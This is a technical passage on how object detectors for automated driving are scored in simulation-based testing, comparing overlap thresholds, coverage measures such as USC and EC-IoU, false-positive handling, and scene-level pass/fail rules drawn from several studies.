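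The labels may also mask some bad cases. The boxes in Schuster and colleagues' data set came from a map of which visible pixels belong to which object, with corrections by hand. If a van hides half of a car, the "true" box may surround only the visible half. A detector that draws the same box then gets a factor of 1, even though its box is the theorem's worst case when measured against the whole car.

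The theorem avoids the problem of new scenes, but only when the detector finds the car and its box reaches the minimum IoU, a.

As with the overlap threshold, a tester can choose the allowed enlargement later. If the tester records the largest enlargement that any accepted box in each scene needs to cover its car, they can list the scenes that fail at any given enlargement.

### Adding the planner's buffer

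If the planner already keeps a buffer of width X on both sides of each box, the developer can enlarge the boxes by less. Schuster and colleagues reduce the enlargement factor from k to k − 2X/W, with a minimum of 1, where W is the greatest apparent width of a car. To calculate W, they take the largest car that German traffic law allows, 2.5 metres wide and 7 metres long, and turn it so that its diagonal faces the camera, which gives 7.43 metres. With a = 0.5, k is 3, and a buffer of 50 centimetres reduces the factor to 3 − 1/7.43, or 2.87.

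The buffer hardly helps because its width is fixed, while the part of the car that a box may leave out grows with the car's size. A higher IoU helps much more. Schuster and colleagues find that at an IoU of 0.9, a buffer of 82 centimetres is enough without any enlargement. This is slightly cautious, because a box with that IoU can leave out at most a tenth of the car's width, or 74 centimetres.

### Margins based on statistics

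With conformal prediction, a developer can choose margins from data and still get a guarantee, though a weaker one. The developer measures the detector's errors on calibration images and widens later boxes by a margin that would have covered a chosen share of those errors. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (Ries, Sbeyti and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to each edge of the box and counts a car as covered only if the widened box contains it completely.

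Their results on KITTI show a trade-off between containment and overlap. With the same margin for every box, a stricter setting raised the share of objects fully contained from 77% to 88% but lowered the average IoU of the widened boxes from 68% to 59%. With margins based on the detector's estimate of its uncertainty, containment rose from 76% to 88% and IoU fell from 77% to 70%. A developer who widens boxes for safety and then tests them against KITTI's overlap threshold of 0.7 will therefore see many fail because they are too big.

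The guarantee has two limits that matter for scenario-based tests. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that many of these methods calibrate only the boxes of objects the detector found, which leaves out missed objects. The methods it reviews also assume that the calibration and test images are interchangeable, as if drawn at random from one pool. A falsification search breaks this assumption because it deliberately selects difficult scenes.

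### Coverage as seen from the vehicle

Full containment treats all sides of a car alike, but the vehicle carrying the detector can only run into the sides that face it. Suppose a car 4.5 metres long is straight ahead, with its rear bumper 20 metres away. One detector predicts a box of the right size but 70 centimetres too near, and another predicts the same box 70 centimetres too far away.

| | Box 70 cm too near | Box 70 cm too far |
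|---|---|---|
| Predicted distance to the rear bumper | 19.3 m | 20.7 m |
| IoU | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Error in the centre position | 0.7 m | 0.7 m |
| Part of the car left uncovered | the front 70 cm | the rear 70 cm |
| USC score | 1 | 0.90 |
| EC-IoU (α = 4) | 0.78 | 0.68 |

Both boxes pass the overlap test at 0.7, and the nuScenes distance measure doesn't distinguish them. But if a planner is set to stop half a metre behind the car, the vehicle will stop 1.2 metres behind it with the first box and hit it with the second. The measures in the last two rows do distinguish the boxes.

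Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *USC*, require a 3D box to cover the car as seen from the vehicle. USC stands for "uncompromising spatial constraints", and there are two of them:

- In the camera's view, the predicted box must enclose the real one.
- Seen from above, the nearest point of the predicted box must be no farther away than the nearest point of the real one, and the sides of the two boxes that face the vehicle must not cross.

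The ban on crossing sides is necessary because a box at the wrong angle can have one corner nearer than the real car and still leave a corner of the car uncovered.

The USC score turns this verdict into a number from 0 to 1 by multiplying two quantities. The first is the share of the real box's area in the camera image that the predicted box covers. The second is the geometric mean of three distance ratios, one each for the nearest, leftmost and rightmost points as seen from the vehicle. If a point is d away on the real box and p away on the predicted one, its ratio is d / max(d, p). For the box that is too far, each ratio is about 20/20.7, or 0.97. If the camera is level with the car's roof, the box covers 93% of the car's area in the image, which gives a score of 0.90.

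USC doesn't penalise boxes for being too near or too large. The box in the example could be 2 metres too near, with an IoU of 0.38, and still score 1. This is reasonable if the only danger is hitting the car ahead, but it doesn't account for the sudden braking that Deng and colleagues warn about.

EC-IoU (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) is a compromise that keeps the overlap formula but gives more weight to the parts of the car nearest the vehicle. The weight of each point is the vehicle's distance to the car's centre divided by its distance to that point, raised to a power α. With α = 0 the result is ordinary IoU, and a higher α favours the near side more. In the example, α = 4 is enough for the near box to pass a threshold of 0.7 and the far box to fail. The weights are almost equal across a distant car, so the measure is then close to ordinary IoU.

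The difference between IoU and EC-IoU is largest for long vehicles. Liao and colleagues scored four detectors on nuScenes, and for cars the two measures never differed by more than 0.04. For trucks, all four scored clearly lower on EC-IoU, and one camera-based detector scored 0.71 on IoU but 0.53 on EC-IoU.

Deng and colleagues measure the error in metres instead. Their support distance error compares the true and predicted distances from the object's boundary to two lines through the ego vehicle, one along its heading and one across it. The error is positive when the box protrudes beyond the object and negative when it leaves part of the object uncovered. A tester can therefore set separate limits, for example no more than 30 centimetres uncovered but up to a metre of protrusion. *Contour Errors*, from 2025, uses distances between the corners of one box and the surface of the other.

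To compare their measure with IoU, they took recorded drives from the Waymo Open Dataset and looked for objects that overlapped an enlarged outline of the vehicle. In some cases both the detector's box and the object's true shape, measured by lidar, overlapped the outline, and in others only one did. The average IoU was 0.90 in both groups, but the average support distance error was 11 centimetres when both overlapped and 16 when only one did. Even boxes that would pass any common overlap threshold can therefore lead to a wrong conclusion about a collision, and their IoU doesn't reveal the error.

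Some of that error comes from using boxes at all, because cars have rounded corners. Within 5 metres of the vehicle, the detector's boxes were off by an average of 11 centimetres, and even the hand-labelled true boxes were off by 6. Requiring the detector's box to cover the whole true box is therefore slightly stricter than requiring it to cover the whole car.

### Whether coverage predicts collisions

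Liao and colleagues tested USC in a closed loop. They put twelve camera-based detectors, ten of them retrained versions of existing ones, in a simulated vehicle that parked itself while a pedestrian crossed its path. The vehicle braked fully whenever it detected an object within braking range. They ran each detector 100 times, with different pedestrians, speeds and lighting, and compared its nuScenes scores with its collision rate.

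| Score | Strength of correlation with collision rate |
|---|---|
| Mean average precision | 0.699 |
| nuScenes Detection Score | 0.806 |
| Mean USC score | 0.814 |
| Average of the last two | 0.925 |

The nuScenes Detection Score combines average precision with the benchmark's separate error scores for matched boxes. Schreier and colleagues found that this score tracks driving performance better than average precision does.

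USC alone is barely better than the nuScenes score. Combining the two works best, which makes sense because USC only scores boxes already matched to an object, and in some runs the detector missed the pedestrian. But with only twelve detectors, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, roughly 0.43 to 0.94 for the nuScenes score and 0.75 to 0.98 for the combination. The test also involved a pedestrian and a vehicle that could only brake, so it gives no direct evidence about steering around a half-covered car.

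In *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) repeat these correlations but don't add a new closed-loop test. (The distance ratio printed in that paper can never fall below 1, so it can't penalise a box for being too far. This is evidently a misprint, and the 2022 formula is the one to use.) Their new evidence comes from adding EC-IoU to the training of SparseDrive, a model that learns detection and planning together. The collision rate of the planned paths fell from 0.111% to 0.078%. Ordinary IoU also fell slightly, from 44.0% to 43.5%, so tighter boxes can't explain the improvement. However, they calculated these collisions on recorded nuScenes drives, where other road users can't react to the vehicle.

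In the same paper, adding roadside sensors to a vehicle's lidar raised mean average precision from 57.0% to 67.5% with ordinary IoU as the test for a correct box, but only from 55.1% to 55.8% with EC-IoU at the same thresholds. The roadside sensors helped the detector find objects, but it often placed the objects slightly too far from the vehicle.

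## False positives: duplicate boxes, phantom cars and unlabelled objects

A detector can draw a good box on every car in a scene and still fail it by returning other boxes that match no car. Scoring software counts each of these as one false positive, whatever the cause. Suppose a detector has found one car with a good box, at an overlap threshold of 0.5, and returns one more box:

| The extra box | What is really there | Misses | Precision | Recall |
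|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate: a second box on the same car | the car already found | 0 | 50% | 100% |
| Misplaced box: a loose box on a second car, with an IoU of 0.4 | a car, slightly to one side | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Phantom car: a box on empty road | nothing | 0 | 50% | 100% |
| Unlabelled object: a box on a parked car missing from the ground truth | a car | 0 | 50% | 100% |

Precision is the same in every row. In the last row the detector is right and the ground truth is wrong.

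Bolya and colleagues call a box a duplicate if it has an IoU of at least 0.5 with an object of the right class that a higher-scoring box has already matched. They call a box a background error if its IoU with every labelled object is 0.1 or less. Background errors include both phantoms and unlabelled objects, and only a person looking at the image can tell them apart. Of Mask R-CNN's 100 most confident background errors on COCO, 50 came from bad annotations.

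### One car reported as three

In one image, Fremont and colleagues' network detected a single car as three, a failure made up entirely of extra boxes. Their nine variations on the scene help to narrow down the cause.

| What varied | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Car model and colour | 80.3% | 100% |
| Background | 50.5% | 99.3% |
| Position and angle, slightly | 62.8% | 100% |
| Position, staying close to the camera | 53.1% | 99.3% |
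| Position, with the same apparent angle | 58.9% | 98.6% |
| Position and angle, freely | 67.5% | 100% |
| Background, model and colour | 61.3% | 100% |
| Position, staying close, with the same apparent angle | 52.4% | 100% |
| Position, staying close, and car model | 58.6% | 100% |

The recall figures amount to about four missed cars in 1,350 images. Extra boxes were far more common. If a detector finds the only car in an image and returns n boxes, precision for that image is 1/n, so an average of 50.5% means at least about one extra box per image.

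Changing the model and colour helped most, and changing the background helped least. Fremont and colleagues concluded that the viewing angle and the closeness of the car also contributed, but this table gives only weak evidence for closeness. Keeping the car close with the apparent angle fixed lowered precision by 6.5 points, which they took as confirmation, yet they called a 5.5-point effect of the car model among close cars small. With 150 images per version, chance could account for a good part of either difference.

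Retraining gave better evidence. Replacing 400 of the network's 4,000 training images with new images of close cars raised precision on a general test set from 82.9% to 87.4%. Using cropped, flipped and blurred copies of the failing image instead lowered it to 78.7%. Recall fell slightly with the close-car images, from 92.7% to 91.6%, so a tester who counted only missed cars would have concluded the repair had made the network worse.

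It isn't clear what the extra boxes looked like. Under a literal reading of Fremont and colleagues' definitions, a second good box on the same car is a match, not an error. The original image's precision was 33.3%, so either their software counted only one match per car or the two extra boxes overlapped the car too little to match. Kim and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by stating that duplicates count as false positives.

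### What a planner would do with three boxes

If a detector draws three boxes for the same car and they nearly coincide, a planner that keeps clear of all three will drive much as it would with one. The duplicates cause more trouble if they put the car in different places on the road.

Suppose the software estimates distance from the height of a box, since a car at half the distance looks twice as tall. The real car is 20 metres ahead, and a second box around it has the right width but is 1.5 times as tall as the car. Its IoU with the car is 1/1.5, or 0.67, so it counts as a duplicate at a threshold of 0.5. But the software would place a second car 20/1.5, or 13.3, metres ahead, and the vehicle may brake harder than it needs to. A duplicate that is too wide could make a free lane appear blocked.

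The setting of the detector's duplicate-removal step affects how many duplicate boxes remain. Among the detectors that Bolya and colleagues compared, FCOS had the most duplicate errors because it discards a box only if it overlaps a better one by more than 0.6, rather than the usual 0.5. A tester should therefore score the boxes that remain after all the merging the real vehicle would do. Otherwise the test will count duplicates that would never reach the planner.

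### Stray pedestrians in the simulator

Grand Theft Auto V added unscripted pedestrians to one of Kim and colleagues' scenarios, and the detector labelled a pedestrian as a car. This error fits none of the four kinds neatly, because the ground truth omitted the pedestrian and the detector also misclassified it.

The scenario contained two cars, one partly hiding the other at a junction. If the detector found both cars but also reported a pedestrian as a third car, precision was 2/3, recall was 100% and F1 was exactly 0.8, just too low to pass. The detector could therefore fail the scenario because of one pedestrian, even though it had found everything the researchers had placed there.

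The pedestrians probably also made the failures harder to explain. There was no data about them, so the rules describing the failing scenes could refer only to things like the weather, the time and the distance to the nearer car. When Kim and colleagues generated new scenes from their best rule, the share of failures rose only from 27.7% to 44.9%. They suspect that the pedestrians interfered with the rule-finding method that had worked best in their other scenarios.

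A tester with full control of the simulator could remove the pedestrians, or label them and record a classification error. A classification error would be a more useful result than "phantom car", because a pedestrian was there and the vehicle might have needed to stop.

### Unlabelled objects and "don't care" areas

Unlabelled objects are a much bigger problem in photographs. KITTI's annotators marked some parts of their images as "don't care" areas. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025) explains that these areas contain objects without labels of their own. Under the benchmark's rules, published by cvlibs, a box is not a false positive if it is in such an area or is smaller than the minimum size for the difficulty level.

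The minimum-size rule needs to cover both the labels and the detector's boxes, but until April 2017 KITTI's scoring program applied it only to the labels. At the easy level, which requires a height of 40 pixels, the program excluded a car 30 pixels tall from the ground truth but kept the detector's box around it. A detector was therefore given a false positive for finding the car and no penalty for missing it.

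A tester who copies the "don't care" rule also has to decide when a box counts as inside an area. The right measure is the share of the box that lies inside the area, not IoU. For a box of 40 by 30 pixels wholly within an area of 200 by 60 pixels, that share is 100%, but the IoU is only 0.1.

Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, had people label every visible object in KITTI's 7,481 training images, including those in "don't care" areas. This raised the number of labelled objects from 39,597 to 63,348, but most of the additions were small or unclear. The original labels lacked 961 objects that were at least 40 pixels tall and whose class the annotators largely agreed on, equal to 2.4% of the original total. Pedestrian labels were worse, with at least 18% missing or inaccurate according to the 2025 study.

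The new labels changed the detectors' scores in opposite directions. Average precision rose from 29.2% to 39.4% for Grounding DINO, which can look for any object named in words, probably because many of its false positives turned out to be real objects. It fell from 74.7% to 26.7% for YOLOv8-L, which was trained on KITTI's original labels and had presumably learned to ignore the kinds of objects that KITTI's annotators left out.

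A drawback of "don't care" areas is that phantom cars inside them also don't count as false positives. In a simulator that supplies complete ground truth, the tester can instead exempt individual objects and still count boxes on empty road as false positives.

### How average precision hides duplicates

The Scenic experiment calculates precision from the boxes that the detector returned at one confidence threshold. Benchmarks usually rank detectors by average precision instead, which they calculate by sweeping the threshold from high to low. For each level of recall, they take the best precision that the detector achieves at that recall or higher, then average these values.

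Suppose the three boxes on the single car score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the first is correct. Once the threshold drops below 0.9, the detector has found the only car with a precision of 100%. The next two boxes reduce precision to 50% and then 33%, but recall can't rise, so average precision stays at 100%. Hall, Dayoub and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic Object Detection*, ran this test with one object and a growing number of perfect duplicates, and the score did not change.

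Duplicates do lower average precision over a large set of images if they score as highly as the correct boxes, because they then rank above correct boxes from other images. Low-scoring ones cost almost nothing. Hall and colleagues ran a version of Faster R-CNN on 5,000 COCO images at two confidence thresholds:

| Confidence threshold | Correct boxes | False positives | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
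| 0.5 | 24,523 | 20,444 | 37.4% |
| 0.05 | 29,922 | 130,009 | 39.0% |

Lowering the threshold raised the number of false positives from about 4 to 26 per image, and the score went up. (They counted correct boxes by their own measure, which has no overlap threshold, so the counts aren't comparable with those in other studies.)

This gives developers a reason to leave extra boxes in. *Beyond mAP* (Jena, Zhornyak and colleagues, 2022) studied networks that outline objects pixel by pixel. Changing how one of them removed duplicates raised its average precision on aeroplanes by a point but tripled its false positives. The paper also cites DETR, whose developers gained two points by replacing each "background" prediction with the next most likely class, so that the network in effect reported 100 objects in every image.

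Duplicates have little effect on average precision. Bolya and colleagues calculated that removing all of Mask R-CNN's duplicates would add only 0.2 points at an overlap threshold of 0.5. This small gain reflects how the score is calculated as much as how the network performs. KITTI's leading entry, which scores 98%, could likewise still produce many low-scoring extra boxes. A scenario test will show them only if the tester counts boxes at the confidence threshold that the vehicle uses.

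### Unneeded braking

*Failing to Learn*, a 2017 paper on finding detection errors in driving footage, looked only for missed objects. It gives as one reason that test drivers notice false positives more easily, because the vehicle often stops or swerves for phantom objects. In a test on still images, no vehicle reacts, so a phantom goes unnoticed unless the scoring rule counts it.

Production cars also brake for no visible reason. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2022), opened an investigation into an estimated 1.73 million Honda Accords and CR-Vs after 278 complaints about their automatic emergency braking. The agency said that unexpected braking slows the car rapidly and so raises the risk of a collision. When it extended the investigation to newer models, NHTSA (2024) counted 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that might be related.

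A separate NHTSA investigation covers an estimated 295,125 Honda Insights and Passports, with 475 reports, three crashes and eight injuries. Drivers complained that their cars braked with no apparent obstruction ahead. Honda replied that some customers may not have understood the system and its limits.

These reports describe what cars did but don't establish why. The system may have detected something that wasn't there, or it may have detected a real car and misjudged its path. The reports are good evidence that unneeded braking can hurt people, but we can't reliably infer from them how often phantom boxes cause that braking.

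Suppose a vehicle is driving at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) with another car 30 metres behind at the same speed. The vehicle brakes at 8 metres per second squared for a phantom car, and the driver behind brakes equally hard after 1.5 seconds. By then the vehicle has slowed by 12 metres per second and the gap has shrunk to 21 metres. The car behind closes that gap in another 1.75 seconds and hits the vehicle while travelling 43 km/h faster. If the phantom had vanished after half a second and the vehicle had stopped braking, the gap would still have been 25 metres when the driver behind reacted.

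A phantom can be as dangerous as a miss, but only if it is in the vehicle's path, it lasts, and traffic is close behind. A missed car also does no harm if it is parked well clear of the road. In the 2025 simulations, phantoms made collisions more likely, as misses did. This is a good reason not to score by recall alone, but a weaker reason to penalise every false positive equally. A duplicate box on the car ahead lowers precision exactly as much as a phantom in an empty lane, but the vehicle would have had to slow down for that car anyway.

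## How errors on single cars become a verdict on the whole scene

After matching boxes to cars, a tester counts the correct boxes, false positives and misses in a scene. The tester then has to decide how many errors a scene can contain before it fails. This choice can determine whether a test reports a missed car.

### The rules in the founding studies

The 2018 rule of Dreossi and colleagues requires both precision and recall to be at least 0.75. Kim and colleagues require an F1 score above 0.8, where F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

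F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and misses. A scene with an F1 of exactly 0.8 fails, while a scene with a precision of exactly 0.75 passes the 2018 rule.

Both rules become easier to compare as plain counts. Precision is at least 0.75 when TP is at least 3 × FP, and recall is at least 0.75 when TP is at least 3 × FN. F1 is above 0.8 when 2TP is more than 0.8 × (2TP + FP + FN), which simplifies to TP > 2 × (FP + FN). So:

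- A scene passes the 0.75 rule if it has at least three correct boxes for every false positive, and at least three for every miss.
- A scene passes the F1 rule if it has more than two correct boxes for every error of either kind.

Neither rule is always stricter. If a detector misses two of seven cars and returns no extra boxes, recall is 0.71 and the scene fails the 0.75 rule, but F1 is 0.83 and it passes the F1 rule. A misplaced box can make a scene pass the 0.75 rule and fail the F1 rule, because it counts as both a missed car and an extra box. The F1 rule adds these two errors together, while the 0.75 rule checks them separately.

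Fremont and colleagues calculate precision and recall for each image and average them over the test set, without giving a verdict on any single scene. The average doesn't show how many scenes went badly. Suppose a detector has no false positives and an average recall of 90% over 100 scenes with four cars each, so it misses 40 cars. If it misses one car in each of 40 scenes, no scene fails either rule. If it misses two cars in each of 20 scenes, 20 fail, and if it misses all four cars in each of 10 scenes, 10 fail.

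### One error among one to six cars

The table shows what a single mistake does to a scene in which the detector gets everything else right.

| Cars | One car missed | One extra box | One misplaced box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | recall 0%, F1 0: fails both rules | precision 50%, F1 0.667: fails both | precision and recall 0%, F1 0: fails both |
| 2 | recall 50%, F1 0.667: fails both | precision 67%, F1 0.8: fails both | precision and recall 50%, F1 0.5: fails both |
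| 3 | recall 67%, F1 0.8: fails both | precision 75%, F1 0.857: passes both | precision and recall 67%, F1 0.667: fails both |
| 4 | recall 75%, F1 0.857: passes both | precision 80%, F1 0.889: passes both | precision and recall 75%, F1 0.75: passes the 0.75 rule, fails the F1 rule |
| 5 | recall 80%, F1 0.889: passes both | precision 83%, F1 0.909: passes both | precision and recall 80%, F1 0.8: passes the 0.75 rule, fails the F1 rule |
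| 6 | recall 83%, F1 0.909: passes both | precision 86%, F1 0.923: passes both | precision and recall 83%, F1 0.833: passes both |

Only scenes with four or five cars, such as the earlier four-car example, pass the F1 rule with a complete miss but fail it with a loose box.

The verdict also depends heavily on the number of cars. Suppose a detector has a 10% chance of missing each car, independently of the others, and makes no other errors. It fails 10% of one-car scenes, 19% of two-car scenes and 27% of three-car scenes, but only 5% of four-car scenes, because both rules allow one miss once there are four cars. The detector is the same in each case, so failure rates from scenarios with different numbers of cars aren't comparable.

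The more cars a scene contains, the more a detector can miss and still pass. In a jam of twenty cars, it can miss five under the 0.75 rule or six under the F1 rule. Neither formula depends on which cars are missed, so they could be parked at the far end of the street or directly ahead.

### Counterexamples as training data

Dreossi and colleagues needed a scoring rule to choose training images. Their method, counterexample-guided data augmentation, generates scenes, runs the detector on them, and adds the images that fail to the training set. Their scenes had only one, two or three cars, which made the 0.75 threshold much stricter than it sounds. A scene could pass only if the detector made no errors, or if it found all three cars in a three-car scene and returned one extra box. This strictness seems reasonable for collecting training images, since an image with a small error can still be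 useful.

After initial training on 1,500 images, squeezeDet reached a precision and recall of about 98% on ordinary test images. On counterexamples from random sampling, precision was 61.7% and recall 74.3%. Adding 750 counterexamples to the training set raised these figures to 76.3% and 86.7% on a separate set of counterexamples. Cropping, flipping and blurring the existing images instead gave 69.1% and 80.8%.

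The ranking of methods for finding counterexamples depends on which type of error matters more. Cross-entropy sampling concentrates on regions that have already produced failures. Of the four methods, it gave narrowly the largest average gain in precision (16.1 points) but by far the smallest in recall (6.2 points, compared with more than 14 for each of the others).

As Dreossi and colleagues repeated the cycle of searching and retraining, counterexamples became harder to find. The first round took about 6 hours, the second 14 and the third 26, and they stopped the fourth after more than 50. They treat this increase as an informal measure of growing assurance in the detector, but it applies only under their rule for what counts as a counterexample. With a more lenient rule, the search would have run short of counterexamples sooner, and the same detector would have looked safer.

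### Explanations learned from verdicts

The traffic-island program is one of four scenarios in which Kim and colleagues looked for patterns among the verdicts, using a squeezeDet network that they had trained on 10,000 images from the game:

1. One car cuts across a traffic island.
2. One car partly hides another at a junction.
3. Three cars merge into the ego vehicle's lane, with the rising sun in front of the camera.
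4. The nearest of four cars cuts into the ego vehicle's lane, while an oncoming car strays slightly over the centre line.

For each scenario, the researchers generated 950 images to learn from and another 950 to test on. They represented each image as a list of features, such as weather, time, and the cars' models, colours and headings, and labelled it "correct" or "incorrect".

The researchers then used two methods to search for rules that predict the verdict. A decision tree splits the whole collection by one feature after another. The anchors method starts from one scene and looks for a few conditions that are enough to keep the predicted verdict the same. The researchers ran each method with and without information about activity inside the network, which gave four sets of rules per scenario. They then added the rules to the Scenic programs as extra requirements.

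| Scenario | What passes the F1 rule | Correct: all scenes → best rule | Incorrect: all scenes → best rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (one car) | no errors | 65.3% → 89.4% | 34.7% → 87.2% |
| 2 (two cars) | no errors | 72.3% → 82.3% | 27.7% → 44.9% |
| 3 (three cars) | no errors, or one extra box | 61.7% → 79.4% | 38.3% → 83.4% |
| 4 (four cars) | no errors, one extra box, or one missed car | 89.6% → 96.2% | 10.4% → 57.3% |

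They measured the rules for correct scenes on the 950 test images and the rules for incorrect scenes on 500 newly generated ones. The rise in failures in Scenario 1 is far too large to be chance. (Stray pedestrians may explain the weak result in Scenario 2.)

The fourth scenario has the lowest failure rate, but it's also the only one in which a scene can pass with a missed car. These figures don't show how much of the difference comes from the detector and how much from the scoring.

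Some of the learned rules are also fragile. In Scenario 4, the best rule for failures specifies the models of three different cars and restricts the colours of two. With 14 possible models, only about one scene in 2,700 has that combination, so the rule probably started from a single training image. It still raised the failure rate to 57.3%. Rules from the other three methods had failure rates of 37.5%, 17.6% and 9.9%, the last slightly below the rate without any rule.

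Even a reliable learned rule depends on how scenes are scored. In Scenario 1, the best rule for correct scenes amounts to the other car being more than 11 metres away, and the best rule for failures requires it to be within 8.84 metres. Kim and colleagues find it counter-intuitive that the network does worse on close cars. But with one car in the scene, any error counts as a failure, and the rule doesn't show which error occurred. When Fremont and colleagues tested the same network design in the same game, it nearly always found a single close car but often returned extra boxes. If that also happened here, the failure rule mostly describes extra boxes, and a tester who counted only misses would have had few failures to learn from.

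The 2018 study by Dreossi and colleagues has a clearer case of this problem. They looked for patterns among 500 counterexamples and concluded, from a pattern that occurred in 13 images, that the network does not detect white cars driving away on forest roads. But an image could count as a counterexample because the network drew an extra box, even if it found every car, so these results don't establish that the network misses such cars. To support that conclusion, the researchers would have had to look for patterns in misses alone and check how common this pattern was among images that passed.

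### When the missed car is the one cutting in

In Scenario 4, a car cuts in front of the ego vehicle. The program places it 8 to 9 metres ahead and 1.5 to 2 metres to the right, turned by 30 to 50 degrees. At 50 km/h, the ego vehicle would cover those 8 to 9 metres in about 0.6 seconds. Another car is 30 to 40 metres ahead, and two more are on the left, 14 to 20 metres ahead. Kim and colleagues point out that failing to detect the two intruding cars may be safety-critical.

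The table applies four scoring rules to possible results. The last two columns show alternative rules for the whole scene, which fails either if the detector misses any car or only if it misses the car that is cutting in.

| What the detector gets wrong | F1 | 0.75 rule | F1 rule | Any missed car | Car cutting in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses the car cutting in | 0.857 | pass | pass | fail | fail |
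| Misses the car 30 to 40 m ahead | 0.857 | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Draws a loose box on the car 30 to 40 m ahead | 0.75 | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| Returns two extra boxes on a hedge | 0.8 | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Misses both intruding cars | 0.667 | fail | fail | fail | fail |

The F1 rule counts a scene as a failure if the detector misses both intruding cars, but not if it misses only the nearest one. Any scene where it missed only the nearest car therefore went into the "correct" group, and the rule-finding programs learned from it as a success. The best rule for correct scenes limits the car cutting in to eight models and reaches 96.2%. Some of those successes could be scenes in which the network missed the car cutting in, but the published figures don't separate them.

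### Failing on any missed car, or on a named one

Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, use the any-missed-car rule to train an alarm for detectors on the road, a small network that predicts from the detector's internal activity whether the current frame contains an error. A frame counts as an error if at least one labelled object has no box of the right class at the 0.5 IoU threshold. They chose this rule because earlier alarms were trained on a frame's mean average precision, where averaging can hide a single missed object. Extra boxes don't count as errors, so the alarm isn't trained to warn about cars that aren't there.

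This rule steers a falsification search towards crowded scenes. The detector that misses each car with 10% probability will miss at least one car in 47% of six-car scenes. The search will also find many scenes in which the only missed car is tiny or almost hidden, unless the tester excludes such cars.

*Per-frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection During Deployment* (Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub, 2020) calculates mean average precision (mAP) for every frame and counts the worst k% of frames as failures, with k chosen in advance. This is a convenient way to collect difficult frames, but the number of failures doesn't measure how good the detector is. On one of the paper's driving data sets, a larger network scored 0.499 and a smaller one 0.331, yet with the same k both have the same share of failures. To compare detectors or measure progress, the tester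 needs to keep the mAP threshold for failure fixed.

A tester can also base the verdict on one chosen car. This is simple in a Scenic program, because the tester can give each car a name and look it up in the ground truth. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses a similar rule in a scenario with a stopped car ahead, treating a missed car as hazardous only if it is inside a marked region of interest.

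With this rule, every counterexample is a scene where the detector missed the car the tester cares about. But the tester has to know beforehand which car that is, and the test ignores a car falsely detected in the ego vehicle's lane. Failures may also be rare, since a large car 8 metres ahead is usually easy to detect. A search can therefore run for a long time without finding one.

### Graded scores

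The 2018 study suggests that guiding a search by verdicts alone gives only a modest advantage over sampling evenly. Random sampling produced 103 counterexamples in 10,000 attempts. Restricting the sampling to features common in earlier counterexamples raised the number to 329, but Halton sampling, which spreads its samples evenly and does not use the verdicts, found 287.

F1 isn't much more informative than a pass/fail verdict, because it changes only when a box crosses the overlap threshold. With one car and one box, F1 is 1 whether the IoU is 0.92, 0.74 or 0.53, although a small change could make the last scene fail. A search guided by the IoU itself would keep exploring near that scene. For requirements on a whole drive, the usual graded score is the robustness of a temporal logic formula, which measures how close the drive came to a violation.

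Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2017), in *Systematic Testing of Convolutional Neural Networks for Autonomous Driving*, describe an early search of this kind. It fits a statistical model, a Gaussian process, to the scores of the scenes tested so far. For any new scene, the model gives a predicted score μ and an uncertainty σ. The search then renders the scene with the lowest value of

μ − √β × σ

where β is a constant. With a small β, the search stays close to scenes that already scored badly. With a large β, it also tries regions that it knows little about.

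Graded scores are also useful without a search. In the same study, the researchers generated 1,000 images of one car model on a country road and plotted IoU and confidence against the car's position. SqueezeDet generally did well but had a blind spot on the right at medium distance. Another detector, YOLO, got worse with distance and had a weak area at the far left. A list of failing scenes would have shown the blind spots but not YOLO's gradual decline.

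More recent evidence comes from a different field. *Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues, 2026) tests detectors that help a robot find screws. Its search changes the colour of a small patch of the image and tries to lower two scores while keeping the change small. The scores are the average IoU and the average confidence of the best-fitting box of the right class for each real object, and an object with no such box counts as zero in both. The search produced three to seven times as many failures as random search. Because random search uses no feedback, this doesn't show how much better graded scores are than pass-or-fail verdicts.

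Averaging over objects can also lead a search away from missed cars. Here are three made-up scenes with four cars each and an overlap threshold of 0.5:

| Scene | IoU of the best box on each car | Mean IoU | Lowest IoU | Missed cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0 | 0.675 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| C | 0.85, 0.85, 0.85, 0.55 | 0.775 | 0.55 | 0 |

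A search for the lowest mean IoU ranks scene B, where the detector found every car, ahead of scene A, where it missed one. A search for the lowest single IoU ranks A first and then C, which is the closest to having a miss among the other scenes. This ranking matches the rule that a scene fails if the detector misses any car. If the test concerns one named car, the tester would use that car's IoU alone.

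None of these IoU scores changes when the detector reports a car that isn't there. *MultiTest* (2024), which inserts objects into recorded camera and lidar data, therefore combines separate scores for missed objects, false detections and position errors. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) tests the driving software Apollo and uses the average number of undetected obstacles within range to guide part of its search. A count like this can rise only because there are more obstacles, so it works best when their number is fixed.

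The tester can also keep a separate score for each car. *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI* tried this with driving rather than detection. Five vehicles approached an intersection, and the ego vehicle had to stay at least 5 metres from each. With five separate requirements in order of priority, the search found violations of four of them, or of all five when it ran several simulations in parallel. When the researchers combined the requirements so that only a violation of all five counted, the search found none. They used a different search algorithm for the combined version, which may explain part of the difference. Still, if violating four requirements doesn't improve the score, the search has little to guide it towards violating the fifth.

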